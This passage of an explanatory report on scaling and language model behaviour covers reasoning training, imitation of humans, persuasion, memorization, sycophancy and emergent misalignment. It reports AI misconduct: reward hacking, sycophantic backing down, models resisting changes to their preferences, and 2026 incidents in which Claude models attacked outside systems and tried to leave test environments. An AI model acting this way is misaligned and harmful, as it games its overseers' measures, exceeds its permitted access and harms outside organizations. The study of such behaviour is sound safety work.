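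Long tasks show why the two sides can both be partly right. Suppose a problem takes 40 steps and a base model gets each one right 70% of the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in 1.6 million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model solves it about once in 8 attempts. The base model could already do each step, but for practical purposes the full solution is new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly explains new reasoning abilities as the result of improving skills that a model already has.

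The answer therefore depends partly on how many attempts a model can take and still count as having an ability. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) notes that pass rates over many attempts are an imperfect measure of what a base model can do. Yue's results remain good evidence that reinforcement learning often makes mathematical reasoning more reliable but less varied. They are weaker evidence about long tasks, tool use or the much larger training runs of commercial developers. If a base model occasionally succeeds at a task, developers can find the ability before reinforcement learning by sampling enough answers, but they would probably miss a 40-step solution that appears once in 1.6 million attempts.

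### Reward hacking

Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that earns a high score more common. If the score is a poor measure of what the developers want, the model can raise its score without doing the task better. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek wanted to train R1 to be helpful, but no simple program can check whether general advice is helpful, so they trained a second model to score R1's answers. The second model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared. During reinforcement learning, R1's helpfulness score kept rising while its performance fell on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems that require difficult reasoning.

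Small biases in a scoring model can have large effects, because training pushes towards them at every step. If the scoring model gives long answers slightly higher scores, the model in training will write longer ones whether or not they help. DeepSeek tried to prevent this by keeping the preferred and rejected answers in the scoring model's training examples similar in length. It also used the preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

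DeepSeek scored R1-Zero's answers with fixed rules instead of scoring models. Rules are harder to exploit than scoring models, but a program that checks only the final answer still rewards a lucky guess or two errors that cancel out. Fixed rules also work only where there is a right answer that software can recognize. This may help explain Pachocki's observation that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others. Misbehaviour that a model learns through reward hacking can also spread to other tasks.

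### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

More reasoning doesn't always help. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which accuracy falls as models use more compute to answer. Researchers had previously studied inverse scaling, where results get worse as scale increases, mainly in larger models. Some of those models used their extra capacity to imitate undesirable patterns or rely on misleading clues. The study suggests that current training may similarly encourage models to use longer reasoning in the wrong way. Its tasks were designed to produce the effect, so they show that it can happen but not how common it is in ordinary use.

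Rechecking could improve a model's answers to hard questions but worsen its answers to easy ones. Suppose that each recheck corrects 20% of a model's wrong answers but spoils 5% of its right ones. Repeated rechecking then moves accuracy towards 80%, where corrections and new errors balance. A model that starts at 40% accuracy improves, while one that starts at 95% gets worse. Guo and colleagues report that R1 still reasoned for too long about some simple questions.

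## How closely models came to imitate human writing and conversation

Pretraining teaches a model to predict what a person wrote next, so a model that predicts well can also write much like a person. In 2020 readers had trouble telling GPT-3's news articles from human ones, and by 2026 several models had passed a standard Turing test. But how closely a model imitates people depends heavily on post-training and the prompt, and in at least one respect more training has made models less like people.

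### Why predicting text involves modelling the writer

Knowing something about the author of a text makes the next word easier to predict. Suppose half the pages in a collection come from British writers, who write "favourite", and half from Americans, who write "favorite". A model that ignores the author can at best give each spelling a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69 on that word. A model that uses an earlier "colour" as a clue can give "favourite" a probability of 95%, for a loss of 0.05.

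The best possible prediction is an average over the kinds of writer who might have produced the text so far:

P(next token | text) = Σ_w P(w | text) · P(next token | text, w)

Here w is a kind of writer. The first factor is the probability that such a writer produced the text, and the second is the probability that this writer would continue with that token. Training favours parameters that approximate this calculation because they lower the loss, though nobody programs it into the model.

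To imitate text well, a model also has to account for what people know and want. To continue the record of a chess game, it needs the rules and some idea of how good the players are, since a beginner's most likely next move may be a mistake. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story completed by a pretrained Claude model. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

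### How post-training settles on one character

A pretrained model can imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. According to the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out at Anthropic, post-training selects one of these characters, the helpful assistant, and refines it. In this view, users talk to something like a character in a story the network generates. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to several earlier writers, the first in 2022.

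The theory could explain why training a model on one narrow habit sometimes changes its other behaviour. In one experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names also said that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the early 1880s. Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that its character is a nineteenth-century writer. If such a writer uses an archaic bird name 90% of the time and a modern writer 1% of the time, one archaic name raises that probability to 48%, and a second raises it to 99%. The character's other beliefs then change to match. Marks and colleagues think that post-training resembles this kind of updating, but that it is somewhat too strong to say it is nothing more.

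Researchers have found patterns inside language models that are active when a model reads about sarcastic or secretive people. Adding these patterns to the model's calculations makes its assistant character sarcastic or secretive too. Another pattern distinguishes the assistant from other characters. It exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. This suggests that post-training reuses characters the model has already learned.

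Assistants also sometimes describe themselves as human. One Claude model managing vending machine sales promised to bring a customer's order in person and described its outfit as a blue blazer and a red tie. The theory offers a similar explanation for the emotions that models sometimes express.

Other behaviour is harder to reconcile with a human-like character. Models that are good at advanced mathematics have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the network's limited abilities, much as a novelist who doesn't know a fact can't write a character who does. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because limited ability could explain almost any inhuman mistake.

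They also report a result that the simplest version of the theory would not predict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a user's message about a coin toss, in which heads meant a harmless probability problem and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, although it was writing the user's words rather than the assistant's. Over many versions of the test, the pretrained model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability, so post-training had also changed how the model wrote the user's words.

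Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. One view is that the network has goals of its own and merely plays the assistant, while the opposite view is that it is a neutral simulator and all the goals belong to the character. They expect that much more post-training could produce behaviour that no character explains. Their impression is that an assistant's character still explained its behaviour as well as before in 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, but they have not measured this.

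### Telling machine-written articles from human ones

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reported one of the first large measurements of how well models imitate people. OpenAI asked about 80 people in the United States to judge whether news articles of roughly 500 words came from a person or a model. They were right 52% of the time about articles by the largest GPT-3, when guessing would give 50%. For comparison, they were right 88% of the time about deliberately bad articles, which OpenAI produced by making a small GPT-3 model's output more random. In a test of several sizes of GPT-3, readers' accuracy fell towards 50% as the models grew, roughly following a power law.

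Accuracy varied widely between articles. Readers identified GPT-3's article about a split in the United Methodist Church as machine-written only 12% of the time. They did best, at 61%, on an article about the actor Joaquin Phoenix in which a speaker says "you can change your mind" three times in a row.

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), evaluators judged correctly whether a person or a model had written a text 57.9% of the time for GPT-2 and 49.9% for GPT-3. The largest drop was for stories, from 62% to 48%. GPT-3 was much larger than GPT-2 but had also trained on more text, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. In the GPT-3 experiment, evaluators answered "human" about two thirds of the time, although the model had written half of the texts.

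Readers also looked for the wrong signs of human writing. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) describes a study in which people tended to attribute text to a human if it was more grammatical and used shorter words. The human texts were less grammatical than the models' and used slightly longer words, so a model's text could seem more human because it had fewer mistakes.

By 2026 a model no longer had to be large to write news articles that passed as human. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people on news articles written by people and by six models. Participants could not reliably tell them apart, even when the model had only 7 billion parameters, a twenty-fifth as many as GPT-3. Participants who reported more expertise judged more accurately, so the average may understate what a specialist can detect.

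### Turing tests

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine, both trying to appear human, and then decides which is the person. Many researchers have used an easier version with only one conversation partner. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time after five minutes, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

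Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, used the harder version of the test, in which an interrogator chats with a person and an AI system side by side. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each game lasted up to five minutes. They analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

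All the language models received instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with information about the game and recent news. In some games, two of the models were also told to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator chose the AI system as the human.

| System | Students | Prolific participants |
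|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the character | 69 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 405B with the character | 45 | 65 |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 405B without it | 26 | 47 |
| GPT-4o without it | 17 | 25 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 |

The two groups together judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of games when it played the character and in 36% when it did not. Both versions had the same parameters, so neither size nor training explains the difference. Without the character, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. This fits the idea that post-training settles a model on one character. The default assistant was fairly easy to recognize, but the same network could also imitate a person much more convincingly.

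A score above 50% means that interrogators picked the model as the human more often than they picked the real person. Jones and Bergen point out that the test measures how well a conversation matches the interrogator's idea of a person. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude to be an AI. The human participants might have scored higher if they, like the model, had been told to play a slang-using teenager.

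Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute conversations. They used GPT-5 because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. Playing the same character, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama 56%, while ELIZA won 17%.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to fail to pass as human in Finnish, which is much rarer than English in training data and differs greatly between formal and everyday use. They had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions for the role, so that its success would depend less on their own skill. Each of 36 participants questioned a person and the model and compared their answers. Of these participants, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so few games, the result is compatible with judges being right about two thirds of the time.

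The Finnish judges often took everyday language as a sign of a human, which misled them. When they judged by wording or grammar, wrong answers exceeded right ones by 35 percentage points. Jones and Bergen argue that a model can't win by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than a real person. The Finnish result weakens that argument, since a casual style can help a model win when judges treat it as proof that the writer is human.

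Imitating a particular person is a stricter test than imitating people in general. For *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system to imitate one of the researchers, using ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues then tried to identify the real researcher in a chat. In 7 of 10 rounds they chose the system over a friend imitating the researcher, and in 13 of 20 they chose the real researcher over the system. Neither result differs reliably from chance. The paper also cites a larger project that gave models more than 500 of each person's survey answers. The models' answers to new questions correlated only weakly with the person's own (r = 0.20), and the models did only modestly better than one with no information about that person.

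### Persuasion

A model can be more persuasive than people in conversation without seeming human. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, that compared AI models with increasingly skilled human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat and rated it again. The table gives the average shift in agreement compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

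| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | Lead of the AI models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place.

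The models' advantage came mostly from how much information they provided. They wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, people and models that made more claims persuaded more, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

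The slower, briefer AI also seemed more human than the most persuasive version, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale, so beating debaters is poor evidence that a model converses as people do.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence. Professional canvassers, whose company had raised money for the same charity for years, raised it by 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable when participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The AI models' effect on political opinions also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

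These experiments can't separate the effect of model size from that of post-training, because Hackenburg and colleagues used finished commercial models that differ in both. They do show that a model's effect depends heavily on how people use it. Limiting the speed and length of its replies cut the effect by 4.2 points, about as much as its lead over the coached debaters.

### Where better prediction reduces the likeness

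Reading times let researchers compare models with people without relying on anyone's impression. People read more slowly when a word is unexpected. A word's surprisal measures how unexpected it is for a model, and is the same penalty that developers average to get the loss. If a model's expectations resemble a reader's, surprisal should be high where the reader slows down.

In earlier studies, better language models also predicted reading times better. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022) reports that this trend reverses in larger transformers. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times* (2023), Oh varied both model size and the amount of training text, and concluded that the enormous amount of training data was mainly responsible for the reversal. For most models, the match with human readers was best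 after about two billion training tokens and then got worse. GPT-3 trained on 150 times that many tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 16,000 times as many.

The models probably underestimate reading times because they have processed far more text than anyone could read. A model that has often met a rare surname might give it a probability of 50%, which is a surprisal of 0.7. For a reader who has never seen the name, the probability might be one in 10,000, a surprisal of 9.2, so the reader hesitates where the model's surprisal predicts no delay. Memory may also matter, since a transformer can draw on earlier words that a person has forgotten. The 2022 paper cites a study in which models with access to only part of the preceding text underestimated reading times less.

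This is consistent with the Turing test results, because a model can produce the kind of text that people write even when it assigns different probabilities to each word than people would.

Post-training can also make a model's writing less human. The models in Hackenburg's experiments wrote long messages and used fewer hedges and intensifying words than the human persuaders. According to *Language Model Behavior*, language models with suitable training or examples detected machine-written text better than people did, though the models' accuracy was still fairly low.

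### The "stochastic parrot" objection

Critics argue that even a perfect imitation would not show that a model understands anything. The linguist Emily Bender, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and two colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) ("stochastic" means involving chance). They described a language model as a system that strings words together according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning".

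The argument is strongest as a claim about what training can teach. People learn the word "coffee" together with the taste, the smell and the wish to ask for a cup. A model trained only on text sees the word only alongside other words. With more text, it learns more about how people use the word and writes better sentences, but those sentences still don't connect to the drink. Readers supply that connection because they are used to text written by someone who meant it. On this view, a larger model would imitate people better even if it understood nothing, and no conversation could prove that it understood.

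One argument is that predicting text accurately can require a model to work out what the text describes. A model can't memorize the answer to every multiplication problem, so it has to learn to multiply to predict the answers reliably. Experiments on small networks support this. In one, researchers trained a transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without ever showing it a board. They found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match. This showed that the network was using more than statistics about which moves tend to follow each other.

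Another reply is that the description fits only pretraining. During reinforcement learning, for example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was rewarded for correct answers, whether or not they resembled anything a person had written. Its output was therefore not shaped only by imitating human text, though this doesn't show that the model knows what its words refer to.

Segersven and Henttonen argue that fluent conversation takes more competence than the objection implies, since newcomers to a community usually need years of participation before they can pass as members. But they also cite a test among rock climbers that showed the kind of gap Bender and Gebru's argument predicts. The model used the right slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

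The Othello experiment is good evidence against the claim that models only combine words by their surface statistics. It is weaker evidence about meaning, because the moves in an Othello game fully determine the board, whereas descriptions of coffee don't determine its taste. Whether a model needs sensory experience to understand a word depends partly on what "understand" means.

Imitation tests can't settle whether a model understands. They show whether particular judges can tell a particular model from a person in a conversation of a given length. Changing the prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing what the network had learned, so the win rate can't measure its understanding. Losing isn't a clear sign that a model lacks understanding either, because a model could lose by knowing too much. In Jones and Bergen's games, a lack of knowledge was one of the most reliable clues that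 a witness was human.

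## Unwanted behaviour and its relation to scale

Language models can reproduce passages of their training text word for word, including private details such as phone numbers. Larger models do this more often, and the evidence that size is the cause is stronger than for most other unwanted behaviour. Researchers have also linked scale to errors on certain tasks and to more consistent preferences, but those findings depend more on which models they tested and how they worded the prompts. The models' ability, their training and a faulty test set-up all contributed to the security incidents of 2026.

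### Memorized training text

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile. They gave each model part of a training passage and counted the passage as memorized if the model reproduced the next 50 tokens, about 25 words, exactly.

A tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of test passages a model memorized by 19 percentage points, and the four models followed this trend almost perfectly. The model with 1.3 billion parameters reproduced 40% of the passages. That share is high because Carlini and colleagues deliberately included many passages that are repeated in the Pile, some of them hundreds of times. They estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of the Pile as a whole.

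A larger model might also complete more passages simply because it predicts text better. To check this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on a different collection of text. A GPT-2 model of similar size completed only about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, and larger GPT-2 models did no better. The GPT-Neo models must therefore have memorized the other passages they completed.

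Models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the training text. Prompt length also mattered. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after a 50-token prompt but 65% after a 450-token prompt, so tests with short prompts miss much of what a model has memorized.

The straight line applies only within the GPT-Neo family, and comparisons between families gave less regular results. The size of a 2026 model is therefore not enough to work out how much it has memorized. Removing repeated passages before training reduces memorization but doesn't eliminate it.

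### Tasks that larger models do worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. The organizers tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Entrants had no access to some of these models, which made it harder to design a task around the quirks of one family. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes, and none won first or second prize.

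On most of the winning tasks, scores fell with scale in the majority of model families. Faulty answer keys don't explain this, because people who checked a sample of each task agreed with at least 98% of the intended answers. McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes:

| Proposed cause | Example of a winning task |
|---|---|
| The model follows what it learned in training instead of the prompt | Copy a sentence that contains a spelling mistake without correcting it |
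| The model imitates faulty patterns in its training text | Conclude that P is false from "if P then Q" and "Q is false" |
| An easier task distracts from the real one | Answer questions to which someone has added the word "not" |
| Correct examples in the prompt suggest the wrong rule | Judge whether a bet was sensible when all the sensible bets in the examples won but this one lost |

The spelling task shows how better prediction can make a model worse at following instructions. Small models usually copied the misspelled word as instructed. Larger models more often corrected it, probably because they had learned more firmly which word belongs in such a sentence.

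The decline often reversed at a larger scale. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the 11 tasks on PaLM models with 1 billion to 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the original contest. Accuracy fell and then recovered on six tasks, improved steadily on one, and kept falling on four.

Wei and colleagues tentatively suggest that medium-sized models can do the distracting task but not the real one. Suppose a yes-or-no question contains an added "not". A small model guesses and gets 50% right. A medium-sized model ignores the "not", answers the original question correctly 90% of the time, and so scores 10%. A large model takes the "not" into account and scores 90%. Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also had only one model of each size, so they could not check whether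 the U-shape came from changes in the share of successful training runs, as a U-shaped average did in Zhao's small networks.

The prompt made a large difference. With one solved example, none of the four remaining tasks showed a steady decline in accuracy as models grew. When the example also included the reasoning, accuracy on four tasks rose with size, and models of every size were almost perfect at the logic task in the table. Reasoning models therefore probably avoid some of these errors, although longer reasoning can cause others.

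Even when performance recovers with scale, the largest model may still do poorly. On several tasks PaLM's largest version was no better than its smallest, and GPT-4 still corrected a spelling mistake that it should have copied. Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. This happened on a task that tested resistance to prompt injection, in which the text that a model is supposed to process contains a new instruction. This decline is a concern for agents, which often read web pages and emails written by strangers.

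### Agreeing with the user

Assistants sometimes give up a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one, a behaviour called sycophancy. The usual explanation is post-training, which favours answers that people like. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested this explanation on 13 checkpoints from five model families, taken before, during and after post-training. It found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins.

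Even models that had only been pretrained tended to adopt wrong claims contained in the prompt. They also gave more weight to some sources than others, in the same order as the finished assistants. One would expect this from a model that predicts text, since documents that contain an expert's statement usually treat it as true.

A model might correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, then switch to Sydney when the user objects. Pretrained models rarely backed down like this, but every post-trained checkpoint did. When the user named an alternative, most post-trained models abandoned high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones.

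The comparison suggests that models back down mainly because of post-training, but it doesn't show whether larger models do it more. Sycophancy can also change while a model's size and parameters stay the same. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more sycophantic by strengthening an internal pattern they associated with the word "loving".

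### More consistent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) investigated whether models have preferences that nobody intended. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The model had to choose the outcome it would prefer, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders. They then gave each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, chosen to match the model's choices as closely as possible:

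P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the area under the standard bell curve up to the given number. If x has an average value of 1, y has an average of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the model should choose x about 92% of the time. When the fitted values also predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting, a single ranking can summarize the model's preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues then call coherent.

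More capable models had more coherent preferences. The largest models chose A over B, B over C and C over A in fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three options. Random choices would produce such cycles in 25% of sets.

GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were more opposed to future changes in their preferences, but also more opposed to gaining power by force.

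Mazeika and colleagues describe these as effects of scale, but they mostly compared the models by MMLU score. The models came from several families, so differences in training may explain part of the trend.

Later experiments also raise doubts about the coherence itself. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of the outcomes and used seven versions of each, ordered from least to most desirable. A model that chooses a gift of 100 books over some other outcome should choose 200 books at least as often. The researchers compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes and counted the series in which the model's preference never fell from one version to the next. The table gives the percentage of series that passed for three of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models, from smallest to largest.

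| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |

The largest model was less consistent than the middle one, both with and without reasoning. Even the smallest model was more consistent with reasoning than the larger two were without it. The test is strict, because a fall from 50% to 48% at one step fails a whole series. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of size. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that distillation may have made the smaller models more consistent.

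Consistent answers may also have little effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the choice experiment with seven models, and the fitted rankings predicted 94% of the held-back choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

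Other language models judged the entries without knowing about the reward. Entries written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is not reliably different from chance. When the prompt simply urged the model to do its best, its entry won 76.8% of the time against one written without that urging, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognize it.

Mazeika and colleagues had reported that the most capable models named their highest-ranked option in more than 60% of open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. But naming an option is a stated choice, so Zhou and Ackerman's experiment is a better test of whether preferences motivate a model, though it doesn't show whether preferences affect an agent's choice between two actions.

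Questionnaires borrowed from social science have similar problems. Surveys of models' cultural values assume that the results reflect the model rather than the design of the survey, and that a model's answers on a few issues predict its answers on others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested these assumptions and found serious limitations.

### Reported moods

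The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) applies the method of *Utility Engineering* to moods. In tests of 56 models, researchers placed two conversations in a model's context as if it had taken part in both, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". Separately, they asked it to rate its happiness from 1 to 7 after a conversation.

Across 42 models, the average correlation between the two measures was 0.47, so one accounts for about 22% of the variation in the other. The measures agreed more closely in larger models. Kindness and creative work improved reported moods, while insults and attempts to get around safety rules worsened them.

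In each of the four commercial families that the Center for AI Safety compared, the larger model reported more negative experiences than the smaller one. According to Futurism, Richard Ren, one of the researchers, suggested that larger models may register rudeness more acutely. Models in the same family, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, may also differ in their training, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of size.

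Williams argues that the answers could come from a preference, a judgement about which conversation was better, or role-play, rather than from moods. Anthropic's research on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is compatible with role-play, because it found that the model used the same internal patterns for the emotions of the assistant, the user and people in stories.

Larger models may be more consistent simply because they predict text better. This should also make them better at working out how a person would feel after a conversation, so their answers to two questions about that conversation would agree more often, whether or not the models have moods of their own.

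Some evidence connects models' reports about themselves to their behaviour. The Center for AI Safety found that models tried to end bad conversations when they had the option. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared what models said they preferred with the topics they chose and how they moved through a virtual environment. Stated preferences and behaviour were reliably correlated, though more clearly in some models than in others, and changes to the test altered the models' responses. But a model playing a consistent character would also act in line with what that character says, so these results can't rule out role-play.

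### Emergent misalignment

Developers can also make a model's behaviour much worse without changing its size. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models, or trained them further, on examples of insecure code. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the models then also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, such as those about power, harm and society.

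Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Here "emergent" means that the effect of narrow training spreads unexpectedly to other subjects, whereas in "emergent ability" it means that an ability appears at a certain model size.

Emergent misalignment also differs from a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, because the affected models can still refuse directly harmful requests. Other researchers produced it by fine-tuning Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. In one experiment, they needed only a single rank-1 adapter, which leaves a matrix of parameters W as it is and adds the product of two trained vectors, a and b:

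W′ = W + b aᵀ

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, this means training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Such a small change probably strengthens a tendency the model already had rather than teaching it a new behaviour.

The persona selection model is one explanation for that tendency. Insecure code and bad advice suggest a careless or malicious character, just as archaic bird names suggested a nineteenth-century writer. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this idea. Fine-tuning changed the model's internal activity in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. The model was more misaligned on some questions than on others, and its activity before fine-tuning helped predict how well it would do on each.

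Reward hacking can have a similar effect. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that had learned to reward hack also became misaligned in other situations. In September 2026, it described a further test, in which it deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in settings that encourage reward hacking and then gave it a simulated security exercise that no model could complete honestly. This version attacked an outside company's simulated system in 38% of runs (uncertainty range about 26% to 52%). The ordinary Claude Opus 4.8 and seven other Claude models never did. The two versions of Opus 4.8 differ in training but not in size, so scale can't explain the difference in their behaviour.

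### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

Anthropic ran that simulation as part of an assessment of four real incidents in which Claude models broke into other organizations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

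The test set-up clearly contributed to the incidents. The tests ran without the safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, and the instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if its testing partner had isolated the tests from the internet as intended.

The models' abilities mattered too. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and when one approach failed, Mythos 5 looked for another. A model that could only do short tasks would probably have got stuck before it did any damage.

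But more capable models did not always take harmful actions more often. Anthropic tested its models in simulations based partly on the incidents. For five of these models, the table shows the percentage of runs in which the model took a severely harmful action in a security exercise, or tried to leave its test environment during other computing tasks.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the test environment |
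|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

Mythos 5.1 was the most capable of these models, yet it took severely harmful actions less than half as often as Mythos 5 and never tried to leave its environment. The exact rates are less informative, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In the security exercise, the models took severely harmful actions only when they had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake.

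In the real incident, Mythos 5 had repeatedly reached the same conclusion despite strong evidence against it. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and found no single cause, but concluded that training probably contributed. The company had prepared exercises that contained an impossible task and rewarded the model for accepting failure. It left these exercises out of the final Mythos 5 training, partly because employees found the resulting version more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake.

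To measure the effect, Anthropic took a copy of the model from partway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with more of these exercises. The copy initially averaged 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning. After the additional training, its average fell to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Both versions started from the same copy, so this is good evidence that post-training affects biased reasoning in a model of a given size.

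The incidents alone can't show how much scale contributed, because they consist of only seven runs by four models that Anthropic trained at different times and in different ways. To isolate the effect of scale, Anthropic would have to repeat the same test many times on smaller and larger models trained in the same way.

Even a rise in the number of incidents would be hard to interpret, because the chance of harm depends on two things:

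chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

Suppose one model attempts an attack in 10% of runs and succeeds in 1% of its attempts, so it causes harm in 0.1% of runs. If its successor attempts an attack in 5% of runs but succeeds 60% of the time, it causes harm in 3% of runs. Harm is then 30 times as common, although the newer model attempts attacks half as often.

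## How well abilities and behaviour have been predicted

Developers have accurately predicted a large model's final loss from models trained with a tiny fraction of its compute. Benchmark scores are harder to predict, especially on tasks that every existing model fails. No comparable method exists for predicting open-ended behaviour, including a model's responses to inputs that nobody thought to test.

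### Loss, scores and open-ended behaviour

Researchers at Anthropic described this contrast before ChatGPT existed, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022). They compared a model's average loss to the average weather over a season, and its performance on one task to the weather on a single day, which is harder to forecast. As Google's models for writing programs grew a hundredfold, the share of their programs that solved a given problem barely changed. The share then rose from 6% to 13% when Google roughly doubled the model's size, from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters.

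A developer can measure such a change by running the right test, but may not know what to test when the behaviour is open-ended. The makers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any subject they liked.

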